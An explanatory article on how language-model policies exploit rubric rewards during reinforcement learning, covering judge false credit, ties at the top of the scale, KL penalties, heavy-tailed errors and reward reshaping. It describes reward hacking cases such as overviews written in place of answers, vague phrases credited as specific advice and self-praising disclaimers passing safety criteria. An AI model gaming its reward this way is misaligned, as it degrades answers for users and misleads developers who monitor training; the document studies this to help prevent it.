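# How Weak Reward Tails and Judge Artifacts Let Models Exploit Rubrics in Reinforcement Learning

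## What is a rubric reward, and what counts as exploiting it?

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages in making a language model. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. Each answer gets a numerical score, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from directly checking whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. Medical advice and explanations of a research field can't be checked this way, so developers now often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written for one prompt, and have a second language model, the judge, decide which criteria each answer meets. The resulting score is a proxy for quality, and training can raise it without improving the answers.

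### From checklist to training signal

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the version of the method from which much later work starts. A prompt $x$ comes with $k$ criteria, and criterion $j$ carries a weight $w_j$. The judge reads the prompt and an answer $\hat{y}$ and returns $c_j = 1$ if the answer meets criterion $j$, and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

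$$r(x,\hat{y})=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. A math problem with a known answer is a special case in which the rubric has a single criterion, "matches the answer", with weight 1.

One rubric from their medical dataset accompanies a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. It assigns weight 5 to applying the dosing formula, 5 to recommending about 150 mEq, 4 to explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and smaller weights to showing the calculation, using the patient's data and interpreting the base deficit. The last item, with weight −1, is for failing to mention the risk of overcorrection. Language models wrote these rubrics from reference answers. In *Reward Hacking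 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) handle negative items by giving credit when the judge finds the undesirable property absent. They divide the total by the sum of the absolute weights, so the reward stays between 0 and 1.

In the training runs of Gunjal and colleagues, the policy (Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model) wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, updated the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It turns the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ of the $G$ answers to one prompt into standardised advantages:

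$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives the same advantage, which comes from comparing the answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each update.

An invented example shows how a judge's mistake affects the results of the two formulas. A user describes a sudden, severe headache. The rubric gives weight 3 to the right diagnosis, 3 to conveying urgency, 2 to naming the required imaging, 1 to advising the user to see a clinician, and 1 to clear layout. The policy writes three answers. Answer A meets every criterion except imaging. Answer B meets all five. Answer C is like A but adds that "tests may be needed", and the judge wrongly counts this as naming the imaging.

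| Answer | What it offers on imaging | Reward as judged | Advantage as judged | Reward if judged correctly | Advantage if judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 0.8 | −1.41 | 0.8 | −0.71 |
| B | names the scan | 1.0 | +0.71 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| C | "tests may be needed" | 1.0 | +0.71 | 0.8 | −0.71 |

B and C receive the same reward, so the update reinforces the vague phrase exactly as strongly as the named scan. The mistake also halves B's advantage compared with a correct reading.

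Nathan Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on prompts where the answers barely differ. Suppose that A had missed only the layout criterion, worth 1 point instead of 2, and that the judge had wrongly credited C with meeting it. The rewards would be 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the advantages would be the same as before. A low weight therefore offers little protection when the criterion is the only thing separating the answers in a group.

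The usual training objective is the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Chasing the Tail*). A large penalty coefficient keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a small one lets it move further from it to increase reward. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), however, many GRPO implementations set it to zero, so nothing in the objective pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

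### Why developers turned to rubrics

The older way to train on open-ended tasks uses a learned reward model, a network fitted to pairwise comparisons in which people marked the better of two answers. It outputs a single number without explaining it. Gunjal and colleagues object that such models need many comparisons and overfit to superficial features like length and formatting. A rubric states the criteria for each prompt in words, so a developer can see which criterion earned an answer its credit and can rewrite a bad one without retraining anything. However, the judge that applies the rubric is still a language model, and it may be biased towards features unrelated to quality.

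Early results favoured rubrics. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher (relative) than one trained on a judge's 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric. In that best variant, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so the program never computed the weighted average. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and scored the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain could reflect a better fit to that judge. The baseline used the same judge, which makes this less of a concern, and the multiple-choice gain does not depend on a judge's opinion of quality.

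A smaller experiment by the same team suggests that the checklist format and the expert information in it both help. Training on bare ratings gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each answer with a reference answer, still without a rubric, gave 31.7%. Rubrics written without a reference answer did about as well, at 32.0%, and rubrics written from reference answers reached 35.9%. Generic rubrics, which applied a fixed list ("response is concise" and the like) to every prompt, did worse because they missed what each prompt required.

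Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues compared checklists directly with learned reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). They used yes/no checklists to pick the better of two answers and then trained the policy on those pairs, a simpler procedure than GRPO. Of the methods they tried, only checklists improved the policy on all five benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, the average rose from 77.3 to 78.6 with checklists and fell to 76.0 with either of two well-regarded reward models. But one of those reward models did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

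In the same project's initial runs, the policy sometimes exploited the checklists by writing a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which evidently satisfied enough items to earn reward. The team then added a criterion to every checklist, at the maximum weight, requiring that the answer address the request directly and without off-topic material.

Rubrics have since moved beyond research prototypes. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, although the developers only partly document the practice.

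### Proxy reward, reference judge and over-optimization

The training judge's score is a proxy reward. Training maximises it in place of quality, which nobody can measure directly. To check whether quality rises with the proxy, researchers have the same answers graded by a reference judge, often called the gold judge, which is a stronger model or a panel of models used only for evaluation. The main reason not to train against the reference judge is price. During training, a judge must grade every answer at every step, and the reference judge in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cost about twenty times as much as the training judge.

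A reference judge makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three models from different companies and describe it as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. Because of such mistakes, Yang and colleagues put little weight on the size of the gap between the two judges' scores and look at whether each score rises or falls. A reference judge that is always too harsh will give lower scores than the training judge throughout, but constant harshness cannot make its score fall while the other rises. They concede that this argument fails if the reference judge's errors change as the policy's style changes.

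The classic example of a proxy reward diverging from quality predates rubrics. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a policy trains for too long against a learned reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. When they optimised policies against the proxies, the 6-billion-parameter model's score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

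Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each set-up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and any movement past that point costs quality. A smaller $\beta$ pushes the peak further out. Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that it worked much like stopping early. It did not buy a higher gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

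Their analysis also shows that the observed decline in true quality can't be explained by a proxy that is just the true score plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would then partly select for lucky noise, so true quality would lag behind the proxy, but it would never fall. The decline must involve something else, such as errors that a policy can seek out.

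Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since accounted for the amount of training data. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Because the gain depends on $M$ only through its logarithm, doubling the data justifies only a slightly larger KL divergence. A rubric reward has no obvious counterpart to $M$, so this formula can't be applied directly to decide when to stop rubric training. Even so, policies trained on rubrics have since shown the same rise and fall.

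Over-optimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Aouad and colleagues use a narrower definition that requires true reward to decline. For rubrics, it makes sense to include stalls too, because a score that rises while quality stays flat already misleads anyone reading the training curve.

### What counts as exploitation

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance as measured by the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic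 alone outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the owner is worse off. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the robot's possible cleaning plans. But if policies can choose actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant.

By that standard almost every useful rubric is hackable, so the definition is better suited to showing that the danger is general than to deciding whether a given training run went wrong. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that the proxy must also have been reasonable to begin with, and that an outcome should count as hacking only if its true reward falls below a threshold.

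Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into true quality, a bias term and random noise. They count it as hacking when the expected bias grows during training while expected quality stays flat or declines. This definition fits answer C in the headache example, where the extra 0.2 came from the judge's error. It fits less well when the judge applies every criterion correctly but the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the two cases separately and count both as reward hacking.

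Rubric exploitation means gaining rubric score in ways that do not improve the answer, through either the judge's errors or gaps in the rubric. The policy does not need to intend this, because GRPO reinforces any response that scores above its group's average. If "tests may be needed" scores as well as naming a specific scan, the policy will use the phrase more often.

An answer's score can fail to match its quality at the top of the scale, in the judge's reading, or in the rubric's content. At the top, Zhang and colleagues observe, a rubric can easily give an excellent answer and a merely great one the same score. If a fourth answer to the headache question had named the scan and also explained why it could not wait until morning, it would have scored 1.0, the same as B, and the reward would not have trained the policy to prefer it to B.

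The judge's reading fails when the judge credits something the answer does not contain, as with C, or responds to a feature such as length or confident self-praise. This can happen even when the instructions are careful. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judge in their grading prompt to accept a criterion with several parts only if the answer met every part, but their training judges still gave credit for partial matches. Shan and Shao describe a related problem with the wording of criteria, where an answer satisfies the literal wording but violates the meaning. If a safety criterion is worded loosely enough, a disclaimer such as "I have ensured safety" can satisfy it.

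The rubric itself is incomplete. An answer to the headache question could meet all five criteria and still recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Even a flawless judge would score it 1.0, because no criterion covers doses.

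## Why do grading errors at the top of the scale do the most damage?

A grading error does harm only to the extent that the trained policy ends up writing the answers it affects, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. If a judge mixes up two poor answers that both score low, training makes both of them rarer anyway. Zhang and colleagues turned this observation into a formula for comparing how much harm different kinds of error do.

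### How much weight each answer receives

The starting point is the objective from the previous section, the average reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. Putting both terms under one expectation turns the objective into a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where

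$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy under this objective. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the answer's reward divided by $\beta$.

In the headache example, answer C received an undeserved reward of 0.2 for saying that "tests may be needed". That mistake multiplies C's weight by $e^{2}$, or about 7, when $\beta = 0.1$, and by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, when $\beta = 0.02$.

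To describe the judge's errors, let $R$ be the true quality of an answer, measured as its percentile among the starting model's answers to the same prompt. $R$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The judge gives an answer of quality $R$ the proxy score $f(R)$. Zhang and colleagues assume that $f$ only reorders the answers, so the proxy scores are also uniform between 0 and 1. A perfect judge has $f(R)=R$.

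Under the optimal policy, the average true quality is the average of $R$ with weights $e^{f(R)/\beta}$. Writing $u$ for the proxy score gives

$$\text{true quality}=\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

The term $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the answer that received proxy score $u$. The formula therefore averages true quality along the proxy scale, with weights that grow exponentially with the proxy score. Because quality is a percentile, the result is also the policy's win rate against a random answer from the starting model. The starting model's own win rate is 0.5.

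The KL divergence depends only on the distribution of proxy scores, which reordering does not change. For $\beta$ of 0.1 or less, the divergence is very close to $\ln(1/\beta)-1$, whatever errors the judge makes. An excellent judge and a terrible one would move the policy equally far from the starting model, so monitoring KL during training would not reveal which one is in use.

### What different errors cost

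A smaller $\beta$ concentrates the policy at the top of the proxy scale. At $\beta = 0.02$, about 63% of its answers come from the top 2% of proxy scores and 95% from the top 6%. The table applies the formula to five kinds of error. The win rates are calculated from the theorem and do not appear in the paper.

| Error in the proxy | β = 0.1 (KL 1.3 nats) | β = 0.02 (KL 2.9 nats) | β = 0.005 (KL 4.3 nats) |
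|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| Bottom 90% in reverse order | 0.642 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Top 10% in reverse order | 0.890 | 0.919 | 0.905 |
| Best 1% sent to the bottom, the rest moved up | 0.890 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| Best 1% and worst 1% swapped | 0.806 | 0.590 | 0.139 |

Reversing the bottom half of the scale does almost no harm. Even a judge that ranks the bottom 90% backwards does little harm once the policy has moved about 3 nats, because by then the policy rarely writes those answers. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a proxy can come close to the best achievable result even if it ranks only a small top share of answers correctly.

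The last row is very different, although its error affects only 2% of answers. The worst 1% of the starting model's answers make up about 10% of the policy's output at $\beta = 0.1$ and 86% at $\beta = 0.005$. The win rate peaks at about 0.81 when the policy has moved about 1.4 nats from the starting model, then falls below the starting model's 0.5 at about 3.2 nats. The average proxy score rises throughout, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned reward models.

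In the row above it, the best 1% of answers are sent to the bottom but no bad answers are promoted, and the loss is just 0.01, so nearly all the damage in the swap comes from promoting the bad answers. The policy can still learn from the next best answer when a judge wrongly rejects an excellent one, but if the judge gives a terrible answer top marks, training teaches the policy to write it.

In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues blur this difference by attributing over-optimization to "the inability to reliably distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones". That describes the row with the top 10% reversed, where the win rate ends at 0.905 and does not collapse. If the top share $c$ of answers is in reverse order, the win rate tends to $1-c$ as $\beta$ shrinks. It collapses only if $c$ is large, in which case the reversal moves poor answers to the top. In general, the win rate tends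 to the true quality of the answer with the highest proxy score.

Misordering great and excellent answers still does harm, and percentiles understate it. A win rate of 0.995 corresponds to picking the best of about 200 answers from the starting model, while 0.905 corresponds to picking the best of about 10. A policy trained on a proxy that reverses the order of the top answers loses most of what the extra optimization could have gained. Misordering excellent answers can therefore explain why quality stalls while the proxy score keeps rising, but quality falls steeply only if bad answers are at the top of the proxy scale. Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy aimed mainly at misordering, which was to sharpen rubrics by comparing strong answers.

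Bad answers do reach the top of the scale. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small policy trained against a learned reward model. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, the policy wrote technical-sounding nonsense about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "holographic compass landmarks".

A bad answer can reach the top of a rubric's scale through a judge artifact, such as credit for confident self-praise, or simply through false credit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on judge errors, reports that rubric judges err mostly by accepting criteria that an answer does not meet. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five candidate training judges with their reference panel, and all five wrongly credited more criteria than they wrongly rejected. On science prompts, GPT-4o-mini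 wrongly credited criteria in 19.8% of all judgements and wrongly rejected them in 4.4%. One wrong credit will not necessarily lift a bad answer to the top of a long rubric, but wrong credits are more common than wrong rejections and do more harm.

### Where real training departs from the theorem

The formula describes the exact optimum, which real training does not reach. GRPO can reinforce an answer only after the policy has written it. If an exploitable kind of answer makes up 1% of the starting model's output, a group of 16 answers will contain at least one such answer about 15% of the time. An exploit the starting model almost never produces may stay undiscovered for the whole run. Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately built biases into a judge and found that the policy never exploited them in two of eight settings.

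The theorem also treats the proxy score as a function of true quality alone, so all answers of equal quality get equal scores. Real judges respond to features that some bad answers have and others lack. The formula still works if we replace $f^{-1}(u)$ with the average true quality of all answers with proxy score $u$. The win rate then depends strongly on the share of top-scoring answers that are good. If half of the top 1% of proxy scores belong to excellent answers and half to the worst ones, the win rate at $\beta = 0.005$ is 0.567, compared with 0.139 if they all belong to the worst ones.

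Rubric scores also come in steps, and many answers tie, which breaks the assumption of uniform proxy scores. A tie does less harm than a reversal. If the best 10% of answers all scored 1.0 and everything else scored lower, a policy trained with a tiny penalty would produce those top answers in the same relative proportions as the starting model, and its win rate would be 0.95. Ties also make the KL divergence depend on the errors. In this example, it could not exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats.

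The coefficient $\beta$ has a different meaning in GRPO too. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any rescaling that the whole group shares, as Yang and colleagues point out, but it does not change the KL penalty. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the division makes reward differences five times as large, and a coefficient of 0.01 acts like 0.002 on the original scale. As the answers become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward.

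These departures make the table unsuitable for predicting the win rate of a particular run. The top of the scale still matters because any method that keeps favouring the highest-scoring answers will concentrate on them. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring answers, and only the length of the run and the limits on each update keep the policy from reaching that optimum.

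### Does a KL penalty protect?

The penalty is meant to keep the policy near the starting model, where the reward is supposed to be reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when this works in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility of an answer and $X$ is the error, and find that whether the penalty works depends on how often $X$ takes extreme values.

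A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, writing $\bar F(x)$ for that probability,

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\bar F(x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

A distribution that isn't heavy-tailed is light-tailed, as the normal distribution is. A "heavy" tail refers to how often extreme rewards occur, while a "weak" tail refers to how poorly the highest scores track quality. A rubric can therefore have a weak tail without any extreme rewards.

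For heavy-tailed rewards, the first theorem is bleak. However large a target $M$ and however small an allowance $\varepsilon$ one picks, some policy has an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the starting model below $\varepsilon$. The proof constructs such a policy. It raises the probability of rewards above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which adds roughly $c$ or more to the average. The KL cost is at most about

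$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to nothing as the threshold rises.

Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, a heavy tail. Raising the probability of a reward above 10,000 to one in a thousand adds at least 10 to the average reward, and the new distribution has a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats from the original. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, a light tail, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

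When the reward is heavy-tailed because of error, the policy in the example gains no true utility. It answers 999 of every 1,000 prompts exactly as before and gives a vastly overrated answer to the remaining one. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They show that such a policy exists but do not claim that training would find it. A hard limit on KL divergence does not rule the policy out, because its divergence is already close to zero.

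With light tails, by contrast, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in reward. If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the expected true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed, so more optimization is always better in this case, even with an imperfect reward.

That theorem depends heavily on the error being independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true utility follows a standard normal distribution. The judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but for middling ones, with utility between −1 and 1, it adds noise that averages zero and has twice the spread of utility. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling answers that received large positive noise, so raising the score threshold never pushes expected utility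 beyond that middle range. Optimization fails here even though the error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of utility.

To find out which case applied in practice, the team examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. A search over a tiny part of the possible texts cannot rule out a heavy tail, and these measurements describe small reward models from before mid-2024, not the language models that now judge rubrics.

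The light tails do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall in such training. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are not independent, because the features that win undeserved reward also make answers worse. They add that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones. If the first explanation is right, the theorem that guarantees good outcomes does not apply to the cases developers care about.

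### Why a maximum score of 1 is not enough

A rubric score cannot exceed 1, so a policy can't raise its average much by giving one absurdly overrated answer in a thousand. Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in their sense.

The swap in the table is also bounded, but it still lowers the win rate to 0.139. A ceiling limits the reward for a single bad answer but not how often the policy produces one. If a bad answer scores 1.0, the same as a perfect one, the policy can raise its average reward by producing that kind of answer every time.

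The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it depends on how rare an answer is under the starting model, not how good it is. Restricting the policy to a share $p$ of the starting model's answers produces a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$. The divergence is 4.6 nats whether the policy writes only the best 1% of answers or only the worst 1%. If a bad habit already appears in a fifth of the starting model's answers, writing only answers with that habit produces a divergence of just 1.6 nats. The penalty is therefore most useful against strange exploits that the starting model would almost never produce, such as strings of random tokens, and least useful against ordinary padding or vagueness.

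Rubric researchers also use small KL coefficients. Zhang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both set theirs to 0.01 in their GRPO runs. At that value, a policy that moves entirely to the worst 1% of answers nominally loses 0.046 of reward to the penalty, while its average score could rise by almost 0.5 if those answers score near 1.0. The theorem gives a win rate of 0.364 for the swap at $\beta = 0.01$, and dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, false credit kept growing despite the penalty. Wang, Hao and colleagues also observed exploitation in training they describe as KL-regularised.

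A larger KL penalty coefficient can help. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, against a learned reward model and raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The proxy reward fell and the win rate rose. By the theorem, this should happen when the peak lies at a small KL divergence, because a stronger penalty stops the policy before it reaches the worst errors. A stronger penalty also limits how much a policy can improve when the judge is good. In the table, raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1 lifts the swapped case from 0.139 to 0.806 but lowers the error-free case from 0.995 to 0.900.

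### Flattening the top of the reward

A different remedy changes the reward itself, so that the policy has less to gain from moving a good score even higher. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived such a change for learned reward models. Suppose that an answer counts as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer with reward $r_{\text{ref}}$. If the aim is to make the policy favour answers in proportion to their chance of being good, the reward to use is the logarithm of that chance:

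$$u=\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Below the reference the new reward rises almost in a straight line, and above it the curve soon flattens out towards zero.

In their example, two answers near the top of the scale would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With a penalty coefficient of 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01. A reward model probably can't tell two such answers apart reliably, so the factor of ten would mostly amplify noise.

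The team trained a small PaLM 2 model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They set the helpfulness reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers. Two separate evaluators found that the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence tested. It also reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling the user to consult a professional. Both parts of the formula were necessary, since subtracting the reference alone changed nothing and flattening around a fixed value of zero made results worse.

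The transformation never changes the order of answers, so a bad answer at the top stays there. It works by reducing how strongly the policy prefers that answer to the ones just below. A hard cap shows the effect most clearly. If every proxy score above 0.9 counts as 0.9 in the swapped case, the worst 1% of answers tie with a much larger group of good ones, and the win rate at $\beta = 0.005$ rises from 0.139 to 0.853. Part of this gain comes from the policy moving less far, to a KL divergence of about 2.2 nats. But an uncapped policy at the same divergence would reach only about 0.74, so the cap does more than early stopping would. With a perfect judge, the cap lowers the win rate from 0.995 to 0.947. These figures are again calculated from the exponential weighting, and they depend on bad answers being a minority of the capped group.

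Fu and colleagues compared several ways of reshaping the reward. Their own method, Preference as Reward, uses $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ without the logarithm, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B for one pass through the data with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO and trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained policies with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusting for response length.

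| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred reward, after Wang, Nagpal and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Clipping failed even though a fixed ceiling on the reward helped in the same project, probably because the clipping limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's rewards. The log-sigmoid reward did much better than the raw one but ended slightly below the starting model, a weaker result than its inventors had reported with other models and data. Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's preference score for an answer matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, but the relationship weakened above that. Flattening the reward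 in that range reduces the incentive to push scores higher.

Their method mainly kept quality high for longer after the best checkpoint, the saved version of the policy that performed best during training, so a developer who stopped at a slightly wrong moment lost less. It did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint itself.

The gains were smaller and less consistent with GRPO, the algorithm that rubric training usually uses. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under the raw reward fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 during training, while Preference as Reward ended near 0.62. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 versus 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute much of their method's benefit to keeping the critic stable, but GRPO has no critic.

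The way GRPO calculates advantages is another reason to expect less from reshaping a rubric score. As the headache example showed, when a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages do not depend on how far apart they are. Reshaping the scores would therefore not change that update as long as 1.0 stayed above 0.8. A cap at or below 0.8 would change it, but only by making all three answers tie, and the policy would then learn nothing from the group. With three or more distinct scores, the shape of the reward does matter, but neither Fu and colleagues nor Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained on rubrics, so it is unknown how much reshaping would help with rubric scores.

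## Why are rewards least reliable for the best answers, and can rubrics be sharpened there?

Training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, which the starting model rarely writes, so a developer has the least evidence about the answers that matter most. Suppose the developer collects two answers from the starting model for each of 5,000 prompts. Both answers will be in the model's own top 10% for only about 50 prompts, and in its top 1% for probably one at most. Nearly all the other comparisons include at least one ordinary or poor answer, so the developer learns little from them about what separates an excellent answer from a good one.

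### Borrowing answers from stronger models

A stronger model can generate any number of good answers, but they are off-policy, meaning that they come from a model other than the one being trained. A learned reward model may reward the stronger model's typical phrasing and layout instead of the quality of its answers.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in medicine. They used a reward model of the standard Bradley–Terry type, which learns a score $r$ such that

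$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the previous section. GPT-4.1 chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the team fitted a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to those choices. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base against it with GRPO. Finally, GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the stronger, finished version of the same model.

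| Who wrote the answers used to fit the reward model | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting model | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Both sets together | 30.7% | 30.3% |

Adding Gemini's answers raised the win rate but left HealthBench flat. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model had learned superficial features that GPT-4.1 favours but that don't improve the medicine. That may be right, but the experiment leaves other explanations open, partly because the combined version had twice as much data. In the Gemini-only version, both answers in every pair came from Gemini, so the reward model could not have used a habit common to all Gemini's answers to tell the preferred one from the other. It may have done badly there because it was not trained on answers as weak as those the policy writes early in training. Zhang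 and colleagues note that other teams have trained successful reward models on off-policy answers, using up to 20 million examples. More data may therefore solve the problem, but specialised fields such as medicine rarely have that much.

Rubrics should depend less on who wrote the example answers. A criterion like "explains why haptoglobin is low" refers to content that any model could provide in any style. Zhang and colleagues grouped their medical criteria by the ability each one tests and found many of this kind, such as calculating an infusion rate or noticing that two lab values don't fit together. However, one of their 20 groups was for structured and clear presentation, which depends partly on the writer's habits.

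Rubric scores may also vary with the source model. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compares rubric scores with results that a program can check. Among attempts at the same task, rubric scores had a correlation of 0.34 with success. But average rubric scores still differed substantially between source models after controlling for the task and the checked result. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in the intermediate work, which a check on the final result would miss.

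### Ties among good answers

Rubrics are also weak at the top of the scale, where answers of different quality can tie at full marks. Ties also occur at lower scores. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that a weighted total can give the same reward to two answers that meet different criteria.

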